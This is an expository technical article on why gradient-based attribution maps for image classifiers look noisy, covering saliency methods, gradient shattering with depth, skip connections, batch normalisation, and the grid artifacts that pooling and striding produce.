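# Noisy gradients in the early layers of neural networks, and whether smoothing makes gradient-based explanations reliable

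## What is a gradient-based explanation, and in what sense is it noisy?

A gradient-based explanation of an image classifier is a map that gives each pixel a number for how much the classifier's score for a class, such as "gazelle", would change if that pixel changed slightly. It is one kind of attribution map, which assigns importance values to the pixels of an image or to positions inside the network. Developers use such maps to find out why a model went wrong, and a doctor might want one to see which part of a scan led to a predicted condition. The maps take little computation, because the procedure that trains a network already computes gradients, but they are hard to read. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows one for a photograph of a gazelle, a speckled image that only roughly matches the regions a person would pick out. The method it proposes, also called SmoothGrad,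 averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Averaging may make the map more informative about the network or only easier to look at, depending on what the speckle is, and researchers use the word "noise" for at least three different things.

### The network and its gradient

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. The image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid, and each filter produces a feature map, a new grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), then sets the negative entries to zero. Pooling shrinks the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and striding shrinks it by moving the filter more than one position at a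 time. After several rounds of this, fully connected layers turn the last feature maps into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a network with five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, and 1,000 logits. The layers near the image are called early or shallow layers.

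Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the logit back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues give the rule for each type of layer. A convolution passes the gradient back through the same filter, flipped. A ReLU passes the gradient where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value. ReLUs and max-pooling therefore act as switches. As long as a change to the image leaves every switch in the same state, the network is a linear function and its gradient stays constant. When a switch changes state, the gradient can jump, however small the change to the image.

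### From gradient to map

The simplest attribution map is the saliency map. For a linear classifier, with score $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the weight on a pixel is a fair measure of how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the logit. Simonyan and colleagues take their absolute values and keep the largest of the three colour channels $k$ at each pixel:

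$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

The logit is a better starting point than the probability because a class can gain probability merely when the scores of other classes fall. The gradient of a softmax probability also goes to zero as the probability approaches zero or one, so a very confident prediction would have almost no gradient to plot. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) derive this result in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*.

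A saliency map measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In the linear classifier, pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score, and the analogue for a deep network is gradient times input:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The product of the gradient and the input usually looks crisper, though some of the crispness may come from the photograph itself. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value zero, the product can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network has recognised the ball correctly.

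Both maps fail when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, commonly a black image, to the actual input:

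$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class. The attributions add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the example, x receives the full credit of 1. The drawback is that the method requires choosing a baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses several candidates and the assumptions behind each. With a black baseline, the black ball also gets zero attribution here, since $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

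Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leaves the pixels alone. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the logit over the $Z$ positions of each map, uses the averages as weights and sums:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big)$$

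People normally compute the other three maps at the input and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer that layer because its features respond to patterns such as object parts and still preserve their locations. The resulting map is coarse, a 14 × 14 grid for the widely used VGG network. The formulas also allow a saliency map at a hidden layer or Grad-CAM at an early one. The methods also differ in how much they average. A saliency map involves no averaging, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line of images, and Grad-CAM averages them over every position in a feature map. Comparing a smooth Grad-CAM heatmap with a speckled saliency map therefore changes both the layer and the amount of averaging.

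### How to tell a good map from a bad one

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Which map to trust depends on faithfulness, which *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines as agreement between the features a map highlights and the features that influence the output. A map's appearance is not a reliable guide to its faithfulness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the standard demonstration, replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps change as the weights are randomized. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through each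 ReLU, produces sharp maps that do not change at all, so they do not show what the network learned.

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the correct explanation for a trained network. Even a purpose-built dataset does not solve this, because the network may ignore some of the relevant features. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand so that the correct explanation was known, but it is unclear how far their results apply to trained networks.

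For ordinary networks, researchers use substitute tests. Deletion removes pixels in order of attributed importance and records how the class score falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. With a good map, the score should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion. But an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect with a hand-built network that behaves erratically on any colour outside its designed set, and concluded that such tests are unreliable.

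A simpler test, localisation, measures the share of the attribution that falls on the part of the image known to be relevant, usually a box that a person has drawn around the object. A looser version, the pointing game, checks only whether the map's brightest point falls on the object. Both assume that the network responds to the object rather than its surroundings. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, some of the attribution for an image of a cabbage butterfly falls on the leaf beneath it. A butterfly classifier might well depend on leaves, but localisation would count that attribution as an error. It would also give a high score to a procedure that outlined the most prominent object in every photograph without consulting the network.

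### Fluctuation between nearby inputs

In one sense, a gradient is noisy if it changes sharply when the image barely changes. Smilkov and colleagues added a faint random perturbation to an image in small steps. The original and final images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the partial derivatives for the three colour values of a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

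Three ReLUs and one input variable are enough to reproduce this:

$$f(x) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.50) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.51) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.52)$$

Below 0.50 all three units are off and the slope is 0. Between 0.50 and 0.51 only the first is on and the slope is 4. Between 0.51 and 0.52 it is 4 − 8 = −4, and beyond 0.52 the three cancel and it is 0 again. The function is a tiny tent that peaks at 0.04. Now compare x = 0.505 with x = 0.515:

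| | x = 0.505 | x = 0.515 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 4 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | 2.02 | −2.06 |
| Integrated Gradients from baseline 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A step of 0.01 doesn't change the output but reverses the gradient's sign. Taking absolute values, as a saliency map does, hides this reversal, but not the gradient's jump from 0 to 4 between x = 0.495 and x = 0.505. Suppose the score is x + f(x), which adds a steady upward trend to the tent. The slopes are then 1, 5, −3 and 1, and anyone who samples the gradient at x = 0.515 would conclude that raising x lowers the score. From that point, increases smaller than 0.02 do lower the score, but larger ones raise it.

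These slopes are all correct. The derivative at 0.515 is −4, but it doesn't describe the function beyond the tent. Some tents are deliberate, such as the one of height 1 that Zhang and colleagues build from ReLUs to detect one exact colour value. Whether a tent matters depends on its height relative to the differences between logits that decide the class, but the gradient shows only its steepness.

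The usual measure of this kind of noise is the correlation between the gradients at two inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, define it for a neuron and two inputs $i$ and $j$ as

$$R(i,j) = \frac{E[\nabla_i \nabla_j]}{\sqrt{E[\nabla_i^2]\, E[\nabla_j^2]}}$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that neuron at input $i$ and the average runs over random initial weights. To make the effect visible they also built networks with a single input variable, much like the tent, and plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. A value of R near 1 means that the gradient at one point is a good guide to the gradient at the other, and a value near 0 means that it is no guide at all.

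### Speckle within one map

"Noise" can also describe how a single map looks, without comparing it to the map for a second input. A noisy map may have isolated bright pixels, fine grain, or sometimes a regular grid. One measure is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values, which is large for a grainy map and small for one with broad patches (the maps need a common scale first, or the brighter one scores as noisier). The Fourier spectrum gives more detail by showing how much coarse and fine patterns each contribute to the map. It also distinguishes random grain, which spreads over many frequencies, from a grid, which produces sharp peaks at a few. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) treats noise entirely in terms of frequency. It estimates a cut-off for each combination of attribution method and network and filters out all higher frequencies.

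Speckle and fluctuation can occur separately. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, which is the same for every image, so it does not fluctuate, but it may still look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that in deep networks the fluctuation causes the speckle. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the attribution method.

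### Differences between trained networks

The remaining meaning has to do with training. Start from different random weights, train to the same accuracy, and the same photograph gets a different map. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each image they computed the average map μ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation σ at each pixel, and compared the overall size of the two:

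$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

For input gradients, this signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than what they had in common. Over three architectures and two datasets, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. For a picture of a golf ball, the areas that individual networks highlighted hardly overlapped with the average. The ratio does not distinguish harmless graininess from a shift in emphasis from one object to another, so Woerl and colleagues also inspected the maps by eye and found shifts large enough to change an interpretation. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) adds that the maps can differ just as markedly when the networks are trained on a fresh sample of images from the same source.

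This variation can arise even when the attribution method is faithful. Two equally accurate networks can depend on different features, as with the network that ignored the centre of its images, and their maps should then differ. The differences are useful to someone debugging a particular network, but they are a serious obstacle for someone who wants to learn from the classifier which features of a tissue sample predict a disease. Studying a single network more carefully doesn't remove that obstacle.

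### Vanishing gradients and shallow networks

Noisy gradients are easy to confuse with vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero on their way back through the layers. For the purpose of drawing a map, one could rescale a vanishing gradient. Rescaling can't fix a noisy gradient, because its size is normal but it has lost its relation to the gradients at other inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that gradients can become noisy without vanishing. In a fully connected ReLU network with a standard random initialisation, the variance of the gradient stays at 1 however many layers lie between the neuron and the output, while the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ for $L$ such layers. With ten layers in between, the correlation is less than one in a thousand. They call this loss of correlation gradient shattering.

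The word "shallow" can be confusing here because $L$ counts the layers between the neuron and the output. A shallow layer of a deep network has a large $L$, and its gradients are the most erratic in the network. A shallow network has few layers, so even its first layer has a small $L$. In the one-variable experiments of Balduzzi and colleagues, the slope of a network with one hidden layer resembled a random walk, with neighbouring points still closely related, while the slope of a 24-layer network was hard to tell from white noise.

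## Why do gradients lose their structure on the way back to the early layers?

The effect of depth is easiest to see in the one-variable networks of Balduzzi and colleagues. With one hidden layer, each of the 200 hidden neurons switches on once x passes its threshold, and the slope at x is the sum of the output weights of all the neurons that are on. A small increase in x crosses perhaps one more threshold and adds one small weight to a long sum, so the slope resembles a random walk. In a deep network, each neuron lies on many routes from the input to the output. When it switches off, every route through it stops contributing, so a change in a few neurons per layer can replace most of the terms in the sum. Counting these routes gives the rate at which the gradients at two inputs lose their correlation.

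### The gradient as a sum over paths

Take a neuron followed by L layers of N ReLUs each. A path starts at this neuron and passes through one ReLU in every later layer, which makes $N^L$ paths in all. The weight of a path is the product of the L weights along it. By the chain rule, a path adds its weight to the gradient if all its ReLUs are on, and adds nothing if any of them is off:

$$\nabla_i = \sum_{\alpha} W_\alpha \, A_\alpha(x_i)$$

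Here $W_\alpha$ is the weight of path $\alpha$, and $A_\alpha(x_i)$ is 1 if the path is active for input $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the last layer's values, which is easier to work with than a single logit. The input affects the formula only through the $A$ terms, so the formula includes different path weights for two inputs that turn on different ReLUs.

Before training, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and, in the standard initialisation for ReLU networks, variance 2/N. Any two paths differ in at least one weight. The product of two independent weights with mean zero is itself zero on average, so the weights of the two paths are uncorrelated, even if the paths share every other step. Multiplying the gradients at inputs $i$ and $j$ and averaging over the random weights therefore removes every term that pairs one path with a different one. Only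 the paths that are active for both inputs remain, and each contributes $(2/N)^L$ on average:

$$E[\nabla_i \nabla_j] = (\text{number of paths active for both}) \times \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L$$

Suppose a network has two layers of four ReLUs, and in both layers ReLUs 1 and 2 are on for one image and ReLUs 2 and 3 for another. Each image has four active paths out of 16, and the only path they share runs through ReLU 2 in both layers. The images therefore share half of their active ReLUs in each layer but only a quarter of their active paths. Each path weight has variance $(2/4)^2 = 1/4$, so each gradient has variance 4 × 1/4 = 1. The covariance between the gradients comes from the one shared path and is 1/4, so their correlation is 0.25.

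### How fast the correlation falls

Balduzzi and colleagues assume the two inputs are "typical", meaning that in every layer half the neurons are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Each input then has $(N/2)^L$ active paths, and the two inputs share $(N/4)^L$. The variance of each gradient is $(N/2)^L (2/N)^L = 1$. The covariance is $(N/4)^L (2/N)^L = 1/2^L$, which is also the correlation because both variances are 1. Each additional layer halves the correlation, because only half of the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other.

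A quarter is what one would expect for two unrelated images. The stability of an explanation depends more on pairs of nearly identical images, which have far more active neurons in common. The theorem does not cover such pairs, but the lemma behind it holds for any pattern of active neurons, so the same count extends to them. If a share p of the neurons in each layer is on for both inputs, and half are still on for each, the inputs share $(pN)^L$ paths and

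$$R = (pN)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = (2p)^L$$

The quantity 2p is the fraction of active neurons that stay on when one image replaces the other. With p = 0.45, one in ten active neurons switches off in each layer. With p = 0.49, one in fifty does.

| Layers to the output (L) | Unrelated inputs, p = 0.25 | Similar inputs, p = 0.45 | Very similar inputs, p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
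| 3 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

A change that hardly affects the gradient three layers from the output can therefore remove most of its correlation fifteen layers from the output. In a real network p varies from layer to layer, and the correlation is the product of each layer's factor. A small perturbation switches more neurons when the switching points are closer together. Balduzzi and colleagues cite an earlier result that the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, so a deep network can have far more places where the gradient jumps than a shallow one.

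The calculation averages over the weights while holding the pattern of active neurons fixed, although in a real network the weights determine that pattern. It also covers only fully connected layers of equal width. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on explaining weather forecasts, writes the gradient of a convolutional network as the same kind of sum. In a convolutional network, two paths from one neuron still differ in at least one filter weight, so their weights remain uncorrelated at initialisation. The counting is harder, though, because neighbouring positions in a feature map tend to switch together. Balduzzi and colleagues expect substantial changes to the set-up to alter the exact values but not the type of decay.

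### Skip connections

Residual networks, or ResNets, add the input of each block of layers to its output through a skip connection, so the gradient can flow back through a block's ReLUs or around them. The path around them is open for every input. In a simplified residual network with one layer per block, each block multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2, where the first term in each sum comes from the skip connection. The correlation after $L$ layers is therefore $(3/4)^L$. This is 0.24 at five layers and 0.013 at fifteen, compared with 0.031 and 0.00003 without skip connections. For similar inputs, the extension above gives $((1 + 2p)/2)^L$, which for p = 0.45 and fifteen layers is 0.46, compared with 0.21 without skip connections.

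The decay is still exponential, and the variance of the gradient now doubles with every layer. Batch normalisation changes both. It rescales each neuron's values over a batch of images to mean zero and variance one. The signal on the main route grows with every addition, but normalisation keeps each block's own contribution at a fixed size, so later blocks make up a smaller and smaller part of the total. Block number l multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/l and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2l). The first block costs a quarter of the correlation, the tenth less than 5% and the hundredth about 0.5%. Some designs also multiply each block's output by a constant β between 0.1 and 0.3, which reduces the loss further. For large L, the correlation is roughly

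$$R \sim \frac{1}{\beta \sqrt{L}}$$

For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 when β = 1 and 0.7 when β = 0.1. The short formula is accurate only when β²L is large, so it would give 1 when β = 0.1. The exact products in their appendix give a variance of 1.99 and a covariance of about 1.41, and therefore a correlation of 0.7. In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is practically zero.

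These gains come from having each layer change its input less. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse a variant that gives the bypass a weight $\gamma_1$ and the layer a weight $\gamma_2$, with $\gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2^2 = 1$. The correlation is then $(\gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2^2/2)^L$. Setting $\gamma_2^2 = 1/L$ keeps it near 0.61 however deep the network is, but in a very deep network each layer then leaves its input almost unchanged.

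### Batch normalisation without skip connections

In a plain network, batch normalisation makes shattering worse. Balduzzi and colleagues recorded which neurons were on in 100 random fully connected networks with 100 neurons per layer. On average, a neuron was on for half the inputs, with or without normalisation. With normalisation, it was on for both inputs in a quarter of all pairs, as expected if its responses to the two inputs were independent. Without normalisation, this proportion rose with depth, and by layer 50 nearly every neuron was either on for all inputs or off for all.

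A neuron that never switches does not reduce the correlation. In the formula, p approaches 0.5 and the factor 2p approaches 1, so further layers barely reduce the correlation. But a ReLU that is always on is just a linear function, and one that is always off contributes nothing. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) derives the same tendency in a different way. In a deep random ReLU network, the angle between the signals from any two inputs shrinks towards zero, so the late layers receive nearly the same signal whatever the input is, apart from its overall size. Normalisation centres each neuron's values, which restores the switching that makes ReLUs useful but also causes the gradients to shatter.

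The formula 1/2^L therefore describes normalised networks. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) notes that typical inputs are common in networks with batch normalisation but not in those without it. The 24-layer network whose slope looked like white noise also centred its neurons' values. The formula should overstate the shattering at initialisation in the original VGG networks, which have no batch normalisation.

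### A test with convolutional layers and photographs

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They built convolutional networks with 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers, with and without skip connections, all with batch normalisation. For 256 random images, they computed the covariance between the first-layer gradients, and they sorted the images into ten clusters by their gradients in the two-layer networks. The covariance matrix had visible structure in both two-layer networks. As the networks got deeper, the structure soon disappeared from the plain ones, but it was still visible at 50 layers in the residual network with β = 0.1.

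To put a number on this, they used the effective rank of the matrix Δ whose columns are the input gradients of the individual images:

$$r(\Delta) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Delta^\top \Delta)}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2}$$

The effective rank of the 256 gradients ranges from 1, when they are all identical, to 256, when they are equally long and all at right angles to each other. Dividing it by the value for a matrix of random Gaussian numbers gives the relative effective rank, which is near 1 for gradients as unstructured as white noise. Averaged over 30 batches, the relative effective rank grew much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones, and a small β slowed the growth. The average gradient over a batch also shrank faster with depth in the plain networks, because uncorrelated gradients cancel.

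This confirms the qualitative prediction for convolutional layers, with two limitations. The gradients come from different photographs, whereas the stability of a saliency map depends on the gradients for slightly altered copies of one photograph. Balduzzi and colleagues also do not describe training these networks, which is consistent with a theory that applies at initialisation.

In a separate experiment, they trained networks to test whether shattering makes deep networks hard to train. They paired each ReLU with a twin that receives the negated input, and initialised the twins' outgoing weights with opposite signs. Each pair then computes W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx, so the whole network starts as a linear function with the same gradient at every input. With this initialisation, networks of up to 198 layers reached accuracies on CIFAR-10 comparable to those of residual networks, without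 skip connections. Ordinary ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth and ended below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier. The result supports the view that shattering obstructs training, but the networks stop being linear as soon as weight updates break the symmetry between the twins, and accuracy alone doesn't show how their gradients behave after that.

### After training

Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training, but they neither prove nor measure this. People who explain classifiers work almost entirely with trained networks, yet the literature often treats shattering as a general effect. Sarpong and Commey call its growth with depth a known property of deep networks, and Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) describe it similarly in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*.

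The path count doesn't automatically carry over to trained networks, because it relies on independent weights, and training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. *The Disharmony between BN and ReLU Causes Gradient Explosion* (2023) reports that in trained networks the weights, activations and gradients tend to stay centred on zero with very little correlation. This is only weak support for treating path weights as uncorrelated, because even tiny correlations between individual weights can add up over an enormous number of paths.

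Few published studies measure gradient correlation layer by layer in trained convolutional networks, and most of the evidence concerns the gradient at the input. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a copy with random noise of at most 8/255 added to each colour value. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. For an untrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine was 0.85. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the cosine falls during ordinary training of the same architecture, and they cite Andriushchenko and Flammarion for the same finding.

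For nearby images, training appears to make the gradient less stable, contrary to the expectation. Both findings could be right, since the theorem is about unrelated images. Training might make the gradients of two different dog photographs more similar while making each gradient more sensitive to faint noise. Both papers also use the gradient of the training loss, which mixes the logits of all classes, so the values for a single logit's gradient may differ.

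The cosine can fall far more steeply in adversarial training, where the network learns from images altered to raise its loss. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion altered the images with a fast one-step method, the cosine for ResNet-18 dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, a single pass through the training images. A similar drop occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where depth cannot be the cause. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

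Path counting also explains this case. For a single filter, the cosine is a weighted count of the positions where the ReLU is on for both images, divided by the geometric mean of the counts for each image. The edge detector left most positions off on the clean image, and the added noise turned nearly half of them on, so the two images had few active positions in common. The collapse is a failure of one kind of training and is little evidence of how often ordinary networks contain such filters. But it shows that noise-sensitive filters can destroy the correlation in a single layer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible in the deep networks.

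Other training methods make the gradient more stable. *SAM* (2020) compared saliency maps before and after adding noise to the image, and the maps changed much less for classifiers trained to resist adversarial alterations than for regular ones. Niu and colleagues got a higher cosine similarity throughout ordinary training by adding random noise to the training images. So depth alone does not determine how erratic a trained network's gradients are.

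*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) also gives an example from an ordinary trained network. As VGG-16 processes successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changes much faster than the score. This example covers only one clip and only the gradient at the input layer. A rapidly changing gradient may also keep more structure than its correlation suggests. According to *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, perturbing the input of a convolutional network shifts the features of the attribution map in space. A fine pattern shifted by a few pixels can have a correlation near zero with the original even though the pattern is intact.

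Niu and colleagues followed the cosine through every layer, forwards and backwards, but only to compare methods of adversarial training. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) examined saliency maps at successive layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It scored the quality of the maps, not the correlation between gradients, so it tests the theory only indirectly. The maps deteriorated at every change of layer size in ResNet-50, but not in VGG-16. Shattering alone should make the maps worsen gradually towards the input, and more slowly in a network with skip connections, such as ResNet-50. The paper suggests that the two networks differ because VGG-16 uses max-pooling before each change of layer size, while ResNet-50 uses it only once, near the input.

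## How do pooling and striding add a grid pattern to the gradient?

The steps in ResNet50 may come from downsampling, which shrinks feature maps by pooling or striding. A layer that halves the height and width of a feature map turns every four positions into one, so in the backward pass the gradient spreads from one position to four. Max-pooling and strided convolution both spread it unevenly.

### Pooling

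Suppose a pooling layer divides a 4 × 4 feature map into four 2 × 2 windows, and each output receives a gradient of 1. Max-pooling passes each gradient to the largest value in its window. Average-pooling gives every position a weight of 1/4, so each position receives a gradient of 0.25.

$$
\text{values: } \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&0&2\\ 0&2&5&1\\ 1&4&2&0\\ 0&3&1&6 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{gradient, max: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}
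\qquad
\text{gradient, average: } \begin{pmatrix} .25&.25&.25&.25\\ .25&.25&.25&.25\\ .25&.25&.25&.25\\ .25&.25&.25&.25 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Both gradients sum to 4, but the squares of their values sum to 4 for max-pooling and 1 for average-pooling. A flat map with the same total also has a sum of squares of 1, so three quarters of the max-pooling gradient's sum of squares comes from variation between positions.

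The bright positions depend on the image, so they form an irregular scatter with one point per window. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) describe similar noise in DeepDream pictures, which are made by repeatedly changing an image in the direction of a gradient. Some of the noise was a regular checkerboard, and some was a less organised fine pattern that they attribute to max-pooling. A small change in the input can also move the points, because max-pooling sends each window's whole gradient to its largest value. If the 3 in the top left window fell to 1.9, that window's gradient would move to the 2 in the opposite corner.

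### Strided convolution

In the backward pass of a convolution, each output position multiplies its gradient by the filter weights and adds the results to the gradients of the inputs in its window. In one dimension, with a filter of width 3 and a stride of 2, the windows cover positions 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on. Position 2 lies in two windows and position 3 in only one. If every weight is 1 and a gradient of 1 arrives at every output, the inputs from position 2 onward receive 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions the factors multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others. Odena and colleagues point out that this uneven overlap occurs whenever the filter width is not a multiple of the stride.

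Even a filter that fits the stride exactly can produce a grid, because its weights differ. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 16 × 16 image x of ones and the filter

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

at stride 2. They sum all the outputs and take the gradient of the sum with respect to the image. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights, and its gradient is that weight. The gradient therefore consists of 64 copies of the filter side by side, with a −1 in the lower right corner of every 2 × 2 block, and repeats every two pixels in both directions. At stride 1, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights and receive 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, with no pattern at all.

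As with a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same for any other image, so it is speckled without fluctuating. In a real layer, the gradients that arrive at the outputs vary, and many filters contribute to each input. The grid disappears only if the contributions happen to balance at all four positions of a block. Networks could learn this balance in principle, but Odena and colleagues found that image generators, which use the same operation in their forward pass, do not learn it easily. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) adds that the grid also affects a classifier's filters, since training updates them with these gradients, and proposes a fixed smoothing layer to prevent this.

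The extreme case is a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2, which uses only one pixel in four, on a fixed grid. ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers, in the skip connections where the feature map shrinks. Skip connections protect the gradient from shattering, but these ones send it to only a quarter of the positions, and the others receive it only through the block's main path. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, reconstructed images from a hidden layer of an untrained ResNet34 by following the gradient. The ordinary network gave noisier reconstructions than a version with bilinear downsampling, which computes each new value as a weighted average of its neighbours.

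### Several downsampling layers

Each further downsampling layer on the way to the input enlarges the existing grid and adds a finer one. Suppose that the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 from the width-3 example passes back through a second layer of the same kind. The positions that lie in two windows now receive 2 + 1 = 3, and the positions between them receive 2 and 1 in turn. The result is 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four positions. The same calculation for up to four layers, with all weights equal to 1, gives:

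| Strided layers | Pattern repeats every | Largest / smallest gradient, one dimension | Largest / smallest gradient, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 positions | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 positions | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 positions | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 positions | 8 | 64 |

Real filters have weights of both signs, and the stride-1 convolutions between the downsampling layers blur the grid, so these ratios only illustrate the mechanism. Odena and colleagues observed the same build-up in an image generator. When the last two layers used transposed convolutions, the generated images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer used one, only the two-pixel pattern remained, and without transposed convolutions neither pattern appeared. The patterns were visible before training, so the architecture alone can produce them.

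*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that every strided convolution or pooling layer in a classifier adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient's magnitude. Olah et al. think this pattern explains much of the fine noise in images optimised to excite a neuron, but they do not claim to understand that noise fully. The grid is easy to tell apart from image content because it stays fixed to the pixel array when the object moves. Shifting the image by a random offset at every step weakens the grid in DeepDream pictures.

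### Measurements in trained networks

In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer. They computed the gradient's Fourier spectrum, averaged it over all directions at each frequency, and fitted a straight line to the result. A steep negative slope means coarse patterns dominate, and a slope near zero means fine patterns are almost as strong. Their main network was ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet50 that adds max-pooling between its blocks.

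The slope jumped towards zero at each max-pooling operation on the way back from the logit to the input, and stayed roughly constant between these operations. An untrained network gave a similar curve, so the effect doesn't require training. Replacing the downsampling operations with average-pooling clearly lowered the slope.

The jumps are weaker evidence than they seem because they occur exactly where the block size changes. Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes from blocks of different sizes are not comparable, since a larger map has a longer spectrum. The swap to average-pooling avoids this problem by comparing two gradients of the same size. But the swap also replaced the strided convolutions, so it does not show whether max-pooling or striding matters more. Muzellec and colleagues mainly blame max-pooling, but some fine detail remained after the swap, and they suspect striding caused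 it.

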